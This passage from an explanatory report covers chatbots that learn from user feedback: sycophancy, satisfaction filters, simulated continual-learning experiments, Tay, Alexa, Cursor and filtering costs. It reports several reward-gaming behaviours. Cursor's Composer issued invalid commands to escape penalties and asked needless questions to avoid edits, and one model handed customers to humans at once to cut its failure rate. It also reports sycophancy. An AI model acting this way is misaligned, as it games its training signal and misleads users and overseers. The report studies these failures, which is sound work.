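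Votes between pairs of replies suggest a weaker preference for validation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often the chosen reply was more validating than the rejected one, minus how often it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among Chatbot Arena's visitors, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects choices by annotators in five countries. Much of the preference concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But when the user had made an invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors are the most like ordinary users of the three groups, because they judge replies to their own questions.

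Training can amplify even a weak preference for sycophantic replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the replies with the highest rewards. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 possible replies are flattering. If 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies are flattering, training towards those 10 raises the share of flattering replies from 20% towards 50%. If only 2 are, the share stays at 20%.

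Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers did not test live users' ratings separately, but their results suggest that a model trained without those ratings would still be somewhat sycophantic.

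### What only the user knows

Those who defend user satisfaction as a signal reply that outside raters also miss things. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A rater who saw only the first request would find nothing wrong with a recipe that contained cheese. This may be one reason paid raters approved of about half the BlenderBot 3 replies that users had marked down.

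Complaints of this kind are common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to screen the complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. They left the rest out of their experiment. But users have the most authority on the complaints that were left out, and these could help a chatbot adapt to the person who made them even if they should not change its replies to anyone else.

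Users are therefore the better judges of tone, length, format and whether a reply meets a requirement they had in mind. They can also report that a program crashed when they ran it. They are poor judges of answers drawn from long documents, facts they asked about because they did not know them, and actions they cannot see. In those cases, a known outcome or an expert with enough time is a safer guide. Personal disputes and dangerous requests also call for an outside judge, because users may reward the wrong reply even when they understand it.

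The type of reaction also matters within each task, because complaints are more informative than praise. A developer can check a complaint that a total is wrong by redoing the sum, but can't check anything from "thanks, perfect". A filter that keeps only the replies that pleased people discards the complaints.

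## What happens when a system keeps learning with no developer checking it

Most of the experiments described so far retrained a model only once or a few times. A chatbot that learns without developer intervention, as Hancock and colleagues wanted in 2019, retrains repeatedly, and each round changes the replies it will learn from next. The best evidence on what happens then comes from one long study of small models in simulated settings. Companies have also described products that learn from live users, but people still supervise all of them.

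### How selection errors compound

Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of a chatbot's successful attempts and a share *f* of its failures. If the chatbot succeeds with probability *s*, the share of failures among the accepted examples is

f(1 − s) / [as + f(1 − s)]

The table shows 1,000 attempts under an invented judge that accepts 50% of successes and 3% of failures.

| Chatbot's success rate | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Failures among accepted examples |
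|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 19% |
| 10% | 50 | 27 | 35% |
| 1% | 5 | 30 | 86% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a weaker chatbot gives it fewer successes to accept and more failures to let through. If training on those failures makes the chatbot worse, the next batch will contain a higher share of them. The reverse can also happen, because a chatbot that improves produces cleaner training data. Neither effect can appear when a chatbot is trained only once on a fixed set of conversations.

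Repeated selection also trains the system toward the preferences of whoever selects the outputs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that repeatedly retraining on selected outputs is a special case of reinforcement learning, provided the examples are suitably weighted. The reward depends only on whether an output is selected. When users make the selection, nobody has written that reward down, so it is hard to control.

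### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small Qwen3 models through 127 simulated runs of up to a year. Most had 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run and learn on a phone without sending the user's conversations to a company. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. That night, software trained the model on those attempts and its most recent earlier lessons. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of values added to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

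Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, searches and browses, then either buys something or runs out of steps. WebShop scores the purchase by how well it matches the request. Kongsilp regularly tested each model on 50 requests it never trained on and reported the average score out of 100. Untrained models scored about 13.

A simulated user who knew the outcome reacted to each attempt. The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, with five runs of each. One of the self-judging runs crashed early.

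| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcome | WebShop's own score, if at least half marks | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's intended reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-judging | The model's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judging with feedback | The same review, with the user's words included | 23.1 |
| No training | None | 14.2 |

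With known outcomes, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. With self-judging, it also rose at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. Scores in all nine self-judging runs then fell in the second week, so a seven-day trial would have made self-judging look successful.

Kongsilp then ran self-judging with feedback for a year. The five runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at an average of 5, with three at 0. A single run with known outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the third week onwards. Changing the adapter did not prevent the decline. Four adapter designs, including two that froze earlier learning, fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

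These runs differed in their use of retries as well as in the judge. When any judge except the known outcome rejected an attempt, the model tried again, and software trained it to prefer a successful second attempt over the first. Kongsilp did not test self-judging without these retries, so they may have contributed to the decline.

### When thanks look like success

Instead of judging itself, a chatbot can rely on a satisfaction reader, a separate model that estimates satisfaction from the user's reaction. Kongsilp's reader received the request, what the user said and what the user did next, but not the result. It stayed fixed during each run, so its standards could not drop along with the chatbot's performance.

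The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Although none of its five runs had learned from more than seven attempts, four scored 34 to 59 on day 14. The fifth scored 6. Kongsilp then introduced more realistic users, who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment.

With these users, two of the five runs of a second version reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper said that was fine, thanked it for trying and left. The reader gave this the top score with a confidence of 0.92, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Each of the three collapsed runs had learned from one to three such failures on its first night.

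A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The test probably overstates how well the third version works, because Kongsilp wrote its labelling guide after seeing the earlier failure and included a very similar message as an example. The third version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

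Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single example of politely giving up on the first night. The other four fell to 36 to 44 by day 30 and 9 to 22 by day 60, while the runs with known outcomes stayed at about 62. Failures made up only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those four runs, but each run had about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the runs with known outcomes.

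Kongsilp does not identify the cause of this decline, but proposes testing whether scarcity explains it by limiting the known-outcome judge to two lessons a day. Repetition is another possible cause. Each night's training used the 150 most recent examples, and a lesson in WebShop supplied three or four of them. The model would therefore keep training on the same attempt for about three weeks at two lessons a day, compared with two or three days at 20 lessons a day.

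### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop users knew whether the purchase was right. For a harder test, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which success depends on a database the customer never sees. The model practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs for each judge and model size.

Only 20% of the conversations that the satisfaction reader accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the model warmly, although it had not cancelled them. The reader had correctly detected that the customer was satisfied, so a more accurate reader would also have accepted the conversation.

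The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed before and after the 30 days.

| Tasks | Known outcomes | Satisfaction reader |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, practised | 28 → 35 | 25 → 2 |
| Retail, practised | 11 → 6 | 11 → 3 |
| Telecom, never practised | 32 → 10 | 33 → 8 |
| All tasks | 23 → 13 | 23 → 4 |

Learning only from successes also made the model worse overall. Nearly three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, which the model already handled better, so even a perfect judge of success can narrow what a model learns. The smaller model did no worse when the reader judged success than when known outcomes were used.

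These results are less certain than the WebShop ones. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, and the final difference between the two judges across all tasks was not statistically significant. The study also had no untrained model for comparison over the same period.

### How far failed lessons explain the collapses

Across 97 WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp warns that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The share of failures also barely distinguished good self-judging runs from bad ones.

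The first night gives better evidence, because every model started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a satisfaction reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed. This was still not a randomised test, since five of the six collapsed runs used the second version of the reader.

One bad lesson could do so much damage partly because the models had learned a simple skill. Untrained models bought something in 19% of the test tasks, while those trained on known outcomes did so in 99%. Their purchases didn't match the requests any better, scoring 67 before training and 63 afterwards. Training had mostly taught the models to complete a purchase, and a few examples of leaving without one could undo that. A chatbot's ability to give good advice might take longer to learn and be harder to destroy.

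All the users were simulated, most conditions had only three to five runs, and larger models may be better at judging their own work. But users who give up politely are a realistic problem, and the 32-billion-parameter model that labelled reactions for the third reader also mistook about half of the politely unhappy ones for approval.

### Testing a new version before using it

Kongsilp's models began running each morning with whatever the previous night's training had produced. The tests measured the decline but could not stop it. An automatic system could keep the previous version whenever a new one scored worse.

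Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, tested a system that checks each new version of a model before accepting it. The system starts from failures that people or a language model have identified, builds training data to correct them and retrains a small model. It accepts the new version only if that version gets at most two test questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. On artificial usage logs with increasing amounts of noise, the system maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios, while retraining on the logs without it lowered performance by up to 43 points. The system also chose its training data carefully, so this result cannot be attributed to the check alone.

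With an automatic check, people no longer have to check each update, but they still have to design the test and supply the correct answers. The check protects only the skills that the test covers. In the customer-service experiment, a test with only airline tasks would have missed the decline in telecom.

### Tay

The best-known warning about learning from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours, users had got Tay to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft had taken it offline. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company's head of research apologised that week.

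Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. According to Neowin, users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of its worst posts were repetition, which a chatbot that never learned anything could have produced. The episode does show how quickly hostile users can find a weakness, and that the company's last safeguard was its ability to switch the chatbot off.

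### Alexa's daily corrections

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is a more successful example. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from people who rephrase a failed request. If many customers follow "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", the system starts replacing the first request with the second before Alexa interprets it. Software updates these replacements daily from three months of anonymised logs.

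In a live test lasting more than two weeks, the system reduced failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after release, replacement requests that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly did harm by 11.8 to 1. Nobody labelled the data the system learned from, but the company still oversaw it. Software blocked replacements that failed more often than the original request, alarms monitored the daily updates, staff investigated large changes, and annotators checked a sample every week.

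*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how, over time, a system's own corrections disrupted its later learning. Suppose Alexa mishears a song request as "play theme", and the system learns to replace it with "play team by lorde". The replacement works, so customers stop rephrasing. "Play theme" then appears in the logs as a successful request, so the system drops the replacement. The errors return, customers rephrase again, and the cycle repeats.

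Treating each replacement as if the customer had said it causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer's complaint counts against the original request, which was fine. Both problems arise because the logs don't separate what the customer said from what the system did.

The revised system compares how often a request succeeds with and without its replacement. The older version became less accurate over time despite retraining on fresh feedback, while the new one improved. In nearly six weeks of live tests in six languages, customers had 23% to 31% fewer failures with the new version than with the older one.

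A widely used replacement that suddenly stopped working could still affect many people before enough complaints built up, so Amazon kept separate safeguards that update more often. Mistakes in this system are also easier to reverse than those in Kongsilp's models, because Amazon can delete a bad replacement from a database, while it is hard to remove one thing a trained network has wrongly learned.

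### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls regularly changing a deployed model's weights (the values inside its network) "a trust problem". Systems that instead revise their stored memories or instructions, with a person approving the changes, are cheaper and easier to reverse. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does retrain models on its users' reactions.

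Its Tab model suggests changes as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

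The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Because the training rewarded acceptance, these figures do not show whether the suggested code was better.

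Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction.

Cursor caused one of the problems by filtering out examples in which Composer tried to use a software tool with an invalid command. Composer normally received a negative reward for failing a task, but it received none if it had issued an invalid command, so it became more likely to issue such commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid commands as negative examples. Discarding them might have seemed harmless in a single round of training.

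Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect than simulations do, and that each trick becomes a bug report, but somebody still has to read the report. Cursor tests every new version for serious declines before release, but in both cases people had to work out what the reward was encouraging.

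### Five updates to a food-delivery assistant

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service model for a food-delivery business in seven regions across the Middle East, Brazil and Hong Kong. They updated it five times between August and October 2026, using failures from its own conversations. They did not train it on users' ratings, which they call "a poor training reward" because most people don't leave one and a late courier can lower the score of a good reply.

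A stronger outside model finds the failures, works out whether the chatbot caused them and proposes corrections. The chatbot then learns by self-distillation, with a teacher that receives the diagnosis and the corrected reply. The table shows the rate of confirmed failures in a fixed set of simulated conversations. It also compares the chatbot's share of satisfied users with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which served other customers over the same period.

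| Version | Simulated conversations with a confirmed failure | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 6.42% | −4.57 |
| First update | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| Second update | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| Third update | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| Fourth update | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| Fifth update | 1.97% | +1.73 |

The final version was about level with GPT-5.4 in user satisfaction, since neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. After the first update, the failure rate fell but satisfaction dropped further behind GPT-5.4's, so a good test result did not guarantee happier users. Engineers were also repairing the surrounding software during this period, which may have affected the results.

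People kept control at several points. Staff fixed faults in the business rules and tools, some unclear cases could go to human reviewers, and a person had to approve each release. The previous version remained available in case the new one failed.

An experiment with another training method shows why one automatic score would not have been enough. Jiang and colleagues trained a version to prefer the corrected replies over the faulty ones. Its failure rate was 1.88%, lower than that of the version they released, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated tasks because it had learned to hand customers over to a human in its first message.

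## What filtering costs and when it pays

Amazon, Cursor and the food-delivery company all had staff to check what their systems were learning. A developer with a smaller budget has to ask whether cleaning the data is worth the money, because even a fully automatic filter needs labels and computing time and discards some good conversations. The harm from not filtering is easier to miss, because the system learns more slowly or develops a fault that nobody notices.

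### What a filter uses up

A filter has to be trained on labelled examples. The self-feeding chatbot's satisfaction classifier needed 1,000 crowdworker ratings for training and another 1,500 for tuning and testing. Language models now do much of this labelling. Kongsilp had a 32-billion-parameter model label tens of thousands of reactions, and building all three satisfaction readers took about eight hours on graphics processors. But labels that are easier to produce can weaken a filter if they are less accurate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters that remove medical text from training data. When the researchers added random errors to accurate labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

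Filters also throw away good data. Kongsilp's third reader was so cautious that models using it learned from only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts. Before dropping WildChat replies that had drawn a neutral reaction, Peng and colleagues searched them for replies close to a message of approval on the same subject, and kept those. This added about 12,310 replies and increased positive examples by 29%. Without them, the reward model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% on chat questions and from 90.4% to 68.3% on preferring a proper refusal.

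Filtering rarely removes data evenly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that keeping only the English conversations in one release of WildChat cut it from 826,319 conversations to 474,405. That may suit a study of English speakers, but a chatbot trained on the result learns nothing from the other 43%. Losing whole groups of people can do more harm than losing the same number of messages spread across all users. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced the better reward model.

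A filter also needs upkeep, including regular retesting, because people start using a chatbot for new things and the filter may make more mistakes on them. Kongsilp rebuilt the second reader nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and testing on it. The reader was set to mistake at most 3% of unhappy reactions for approval. On the unfamiliar tasks, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering.

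Without a filter, a developer needs more conversations to reach the same result, which is tolerable if conversations are cheap. The greater risk is an error that more data cannot correct, such as the complaints about proper refusals in Peng and colleagues' data. Ten times as many conversations would have contained about ten times as many of these complaints.

### A break-even rule

The earlier rule for random errors gives a way to compare these costs. If people mark replies as good or bad and a share r of the marks is wrong, then n marks teach a model about as much as n(1 − 2r)² correct ones. Suppose a filter keeps a share k of the marks and lowers the error rate to s. The remaining marks are worth kn(1 − 2s)² correct ones, so the filter pays if

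k(1 − 2s)² > (1 − 2r)²

The table applies the rule to two invented filters.

| | Many errors | Few errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks before filtering (r) | 20% | 5% |
| Share of marks kept (k) | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong marks after filtering (s) | 5% | 2% |
| Value without the filter | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Value with the filter | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Does it pay? | Yes | No |

In the first case, 200 of the 1,000 marks are wrong. The filter removes 170 of them along with 230 correct marks, so more than half of what it discards is good, but filtering still helps. In the second case, it removes 34 of 50 wrong marks and 166 correct ones. This data was already clean enough that losing the correct marks outweighs the benefit of removing the wrong ones.

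Ju and colleagues' experiment with simulated trolls allows a rough check of the rule. With label-flippers, 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, so by the rule the whole set was worth only 8 correct labels. The combined filter left about 77 labels, 14 of them wrong, which are worth about 31. The rule therefore predicts a large improvement, and the classifier's error rate fell from 31% to 12%. When every user was honest, r was 0 and no filter could have helped, which fits the slight harm that most of the filters did. But the rule is a better guide to whether to filter than to which filter to choose, because by the rule the soft trust score left the equivalent of 39 correct labels, more than the combined filter's 31, yet it produced the worse classifier.

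### Checking old data or collecting new

The same arithmetic limits what a developer should pay people to check data. Suppose 10% of 1,000 marks are wrong and a reviewer finds and deletes them all, leaving 900 correct ones. Matching these with uncleaned data would take 900 / 0.64, or about 1,406 marks, so the developer should pay no more for the review than it would cost to collect another 406.

| Wrong marks | Uncleaned marks that match a review of 1,000 | Most a check should cost, relative to a new mark |
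|---|---|---|
| 5% | 173 | 17% |
| 10% | 406 | 41% |
| 20% | 1,222 | 122% |
| 30% | 3,375 | 338% |

Meta had three crowdworkers judge each of BlenderBot 3's sampled messages, which triples the price of a check. A popular assistant collects new reactions for almost nothing, so its developer can rarely justify paying people to review every message to remove random errors. Paying them makes more sense when their judgements train a reward model that can assess millions of other messages, or when they look for errors that are all biased in the same direction.

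### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that errors are random and that every wrong mark pushes the model in the wrong direction, so it does not fit faults such as dull replies. A model can still learn something from those, as in the fantasy game that Shuster and colleagues ran.

The errors that remain after filtering may also be worse than the ones the filter removed. A filter catches the errors it can recognise, so the ones it misses are likely to have something in common. If they are all complaints about refusals, filtering can pass the rule while the model learns to stop refusing. The rule also gives every correct mark equal weight, so losing a thousand routine requests counts the same as losing all thousand conversations in Welsh.

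The rule also leaves out the price of labels and computing, and the size of the model, although a small model may need a filter when a large one does not.

### The 2019 figures again

Hancock and colleagues' results show how much their satisfaction filter helped, although they argued against developer intervention. The table shows hits@1/20 for chatbots trained on 20,000 or 131,000 human-human examples, with different numbers of imitated replies added. The last row subtracts the losses they reported when they included messages from dissatisfied users.

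| Imitated replies added | With 20,000 human-human examples | With 131,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| 20,000, filtered | 32.7 | 45.5 |
| 40,000, filtered | 34.5 | 45.1 |
| 60,000, filtered | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| Unfiltered set | about 34.2 | about 44.4 |

The unfiltered set helped the smaller chatbot slightly less than 40,000 filtered replies did. How to interpret this depends on the size of the unfiltered set, and Hancock and colleagues do not say whether they kept it at 60,000. Their bot stored about two replies for every correction it requested, so roughly a third of users' messages counted as dissatisfied.

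If the set stayed at 60,000, it held about 40,000 replies from contented users and 20,000 complaints. Training on it gave a score of 34.2, against 34.5 for 40,000 filtered replies alone, so the complaints made little difference and the filter would have done little more than save training time. If the researchers instead added the complaints to the 60,000 filtered replies, the complaints lowered the score from 35.4 to 34.2, and filtering clearly helped.

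The fixed-size reading also shows how much the break-even rule can overstate the damage. If each complaint did as much damage as a wrong mark, a training set made up of one-third complaints would be worth only a ninth as much as a clean one, but based on the scores it is worth about three-fifths as much.

With 131,000 human-human examples, filtering improved the score by 0.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the reading, which is close to the spread between training runs. The scores for filtered data are averages of 20 runs, so they are steadier than a single run, but the researchers don't report the number of runs or the spread for the unfiltered set. The 1.2-point loss in the smaller chatbot is more convincing than this result.

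More ratings for the classifier would have saved few replies, because they reduced false alarms without helping it catch more unhappy users. If a third of 90,000 messages came from unhappy users, raising the number of ratings from 1,000 to 40,000 would have prevented fewer than 4,000 false alarms. Preventing them would also have spared users unnecessary questions, but collecting the extra ratings was an inefficient way to get training data.

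### The computing bill

Filtering a data set by running a language model over every example can take more computing than it saves. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common estimate that a model performs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. If the filter's model is the same size as the model being trained, scoring a data set takes a third as much computing as training on it once, so the filter must discard more than a third of the data to reduce the total. A filter that discards only 1% saves computing if its model is less than 3% of the size of the one being trained. A filter that doesn't save computing is worth using only if it improves the trained model enough to justify the extra computing.

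Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, measured this trade-off by training more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They selected examples from collections of instructions and answers to improve performance on one test at a time, and counted the computing used for both selection and training. The table shows how much computing it took to score the whole pool of about 100 million tokens.

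| Method | What it measures | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with sample questions from the test | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Embed | Similarity in meaning, according to a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity | How well a 7-billion-parameter model predicts the example | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| LESS | How training on the example would change results on the sample questions | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the entire pool takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, half as many as LESS needs to choose the data. When Yin and Rush ignored the compute used for selection, LESS selected the best examples. When they counted it, the two methods that need little compute did best for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The methods that need more compute became competitive at 70 billion parameters, because a 7-billion-parameter model could still select the data. Yin and Rush estimate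 that the model being trained should be about five times as large as the selecting model for perplexity-based selection to be worthwhile, and ten times as large for LESS.

Reusing the scores also helps. LESS matched the most efficient methods when its compute was spread over 10 tasks, and beat them at 20. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, also concludes that compute-heavy selection generally needs a large amount of later training to justify it. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) uses the compute budget to determine how many examples to keep as well as which ones.

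### Selection against chance

Even a filter that takes little compute is worth using only if it beats picking examples at random. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that, on two collections of about a million examples, almost none of the methods tested did significantly better than random selection. Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pool of 5.8 million, with one important exception. The table shows average scores on seven tests after training a Llama model on 326,000 examples.

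| How the examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random, balanced across sources | 47.5 |
| By people, for an existing model | 49.5 |
| RDS+, matched to samples from the tests | 50.9 |
| RDS+, matched to WildChat conversations | 47.8 |
| Least predictable examples | 36.6 |
| IFD, which compares how predictable an answer is with and without its question | 35.7 |

RDS+ compares the model's internal representation of each candidate with its representation of sample questions. Training on the examples it selected worked as well as training on everything when they made up about 6% of the pool, and better when there were more than a million. The extra computation became worthwhile at around 326,000 examples. Selecting candidates by their similarity to real WildChat conversations barely beat random selection, but the seven tests mostly measured skills such as mathematics and coding,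 so this result is weak evidence about how pleasant the model was to talk to.

Two of the scoring methods did far worse than chance, and a larger pool can add to the problem. When Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for each test, IFD's average fell from 38.7 to 35.8 as the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million. A bigger pool contains more examples that a flawed score overrates. A filter that seemed adequate when a chatbot launched could likewise do worse as conversations accumulate over the years.

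Newer selection methods need less computing, but the gains from selection are often modest. The method in *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) uses 69% less computing than LESS. In one comparison on a knowledge test, a small Llama model scored 55.6 with this method, 54.3 with random examples and 53.3 with the full pool. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found that the advantage of the best methods shrinks as the number of selected examples grows. The advantage seems to be larger when the data is worse, as the break-even rule predicts. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 selected examples beat the full collection by 3.3 to 4.9 points on one of the noisier pools, where the gains were greatest.

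All these studies used prepared collections of instructions, which contain fewer trolls and abandoned conversations than a public chatbot's logs. Judging user satisfaction can also take much less computation than the methods they tested. Kongsilp's model for this has only 0.6 billion parameters, so running it would take negligible computation compared with training a large assistant.

Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text. However, they estimate that a model trained on a public collection of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10³⁰ operations to beat one trained on a standard filtered version. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs of the time, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing is limited.

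### Plentiful and scarce conversations

The break-even rule assumes that discarded examples are not replaced. When conversations are plentiful, the developer can replace each one with another that passes the filter. The final set is then the same size with or without filtering, so k drops out of the comparison and any filter that lowers the error rate improves the data. This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues could discard about 97% of WildChat and still get better results than with an equally large random set.

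Such a strict filter uses most of its compute on scoring, because keeping 3% means scoring about 33 conversations for each one kept. If the filter's model is as large as the model being trained, scoring takes about 11 times as much compute as one round of training on the selected data. If the filter's model is a hundredth of that size, scoring takes about a tenth as much compute as the round of training. A developer with abundant data should therefore use a small, strict filter, and can accept that it rejects many good conversations.

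The same filter would do serious harm when conversations are scarce. Even if it removed every error, a filter that kept 3% of the marks would be worthwhile only if more than 41% of the marks had been wrong. An assistant that learns on one person's phone may see 30 tasks a day and has no way to get more. Kongsilp's models got worse on about two lessons a day even though nearly all of those lessons were correct, although scarcity may not have been the cause.

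A single system can have both problems. Suppose a chatbot records a million conversations, 2,000 of them in a minority language. A filter that keeps 3% leaves 30,000 conversations. That may be plenty for English, but only about 60 would be in the minority language, and fewer if the filter works poorly in that language. A developer could set a looser threshold for rare languages and topics, or pay people to review those conversations, since there are few enough to read.

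Correcting an error avoids losing the example. Peng and colleagues relabelled the complaints about refusals instead of deleting them, so their reward model could still learn from those examples. In the rule, k stays at 1, so correction is worthwhile whenever it lowers the error rate enough to justify the work.
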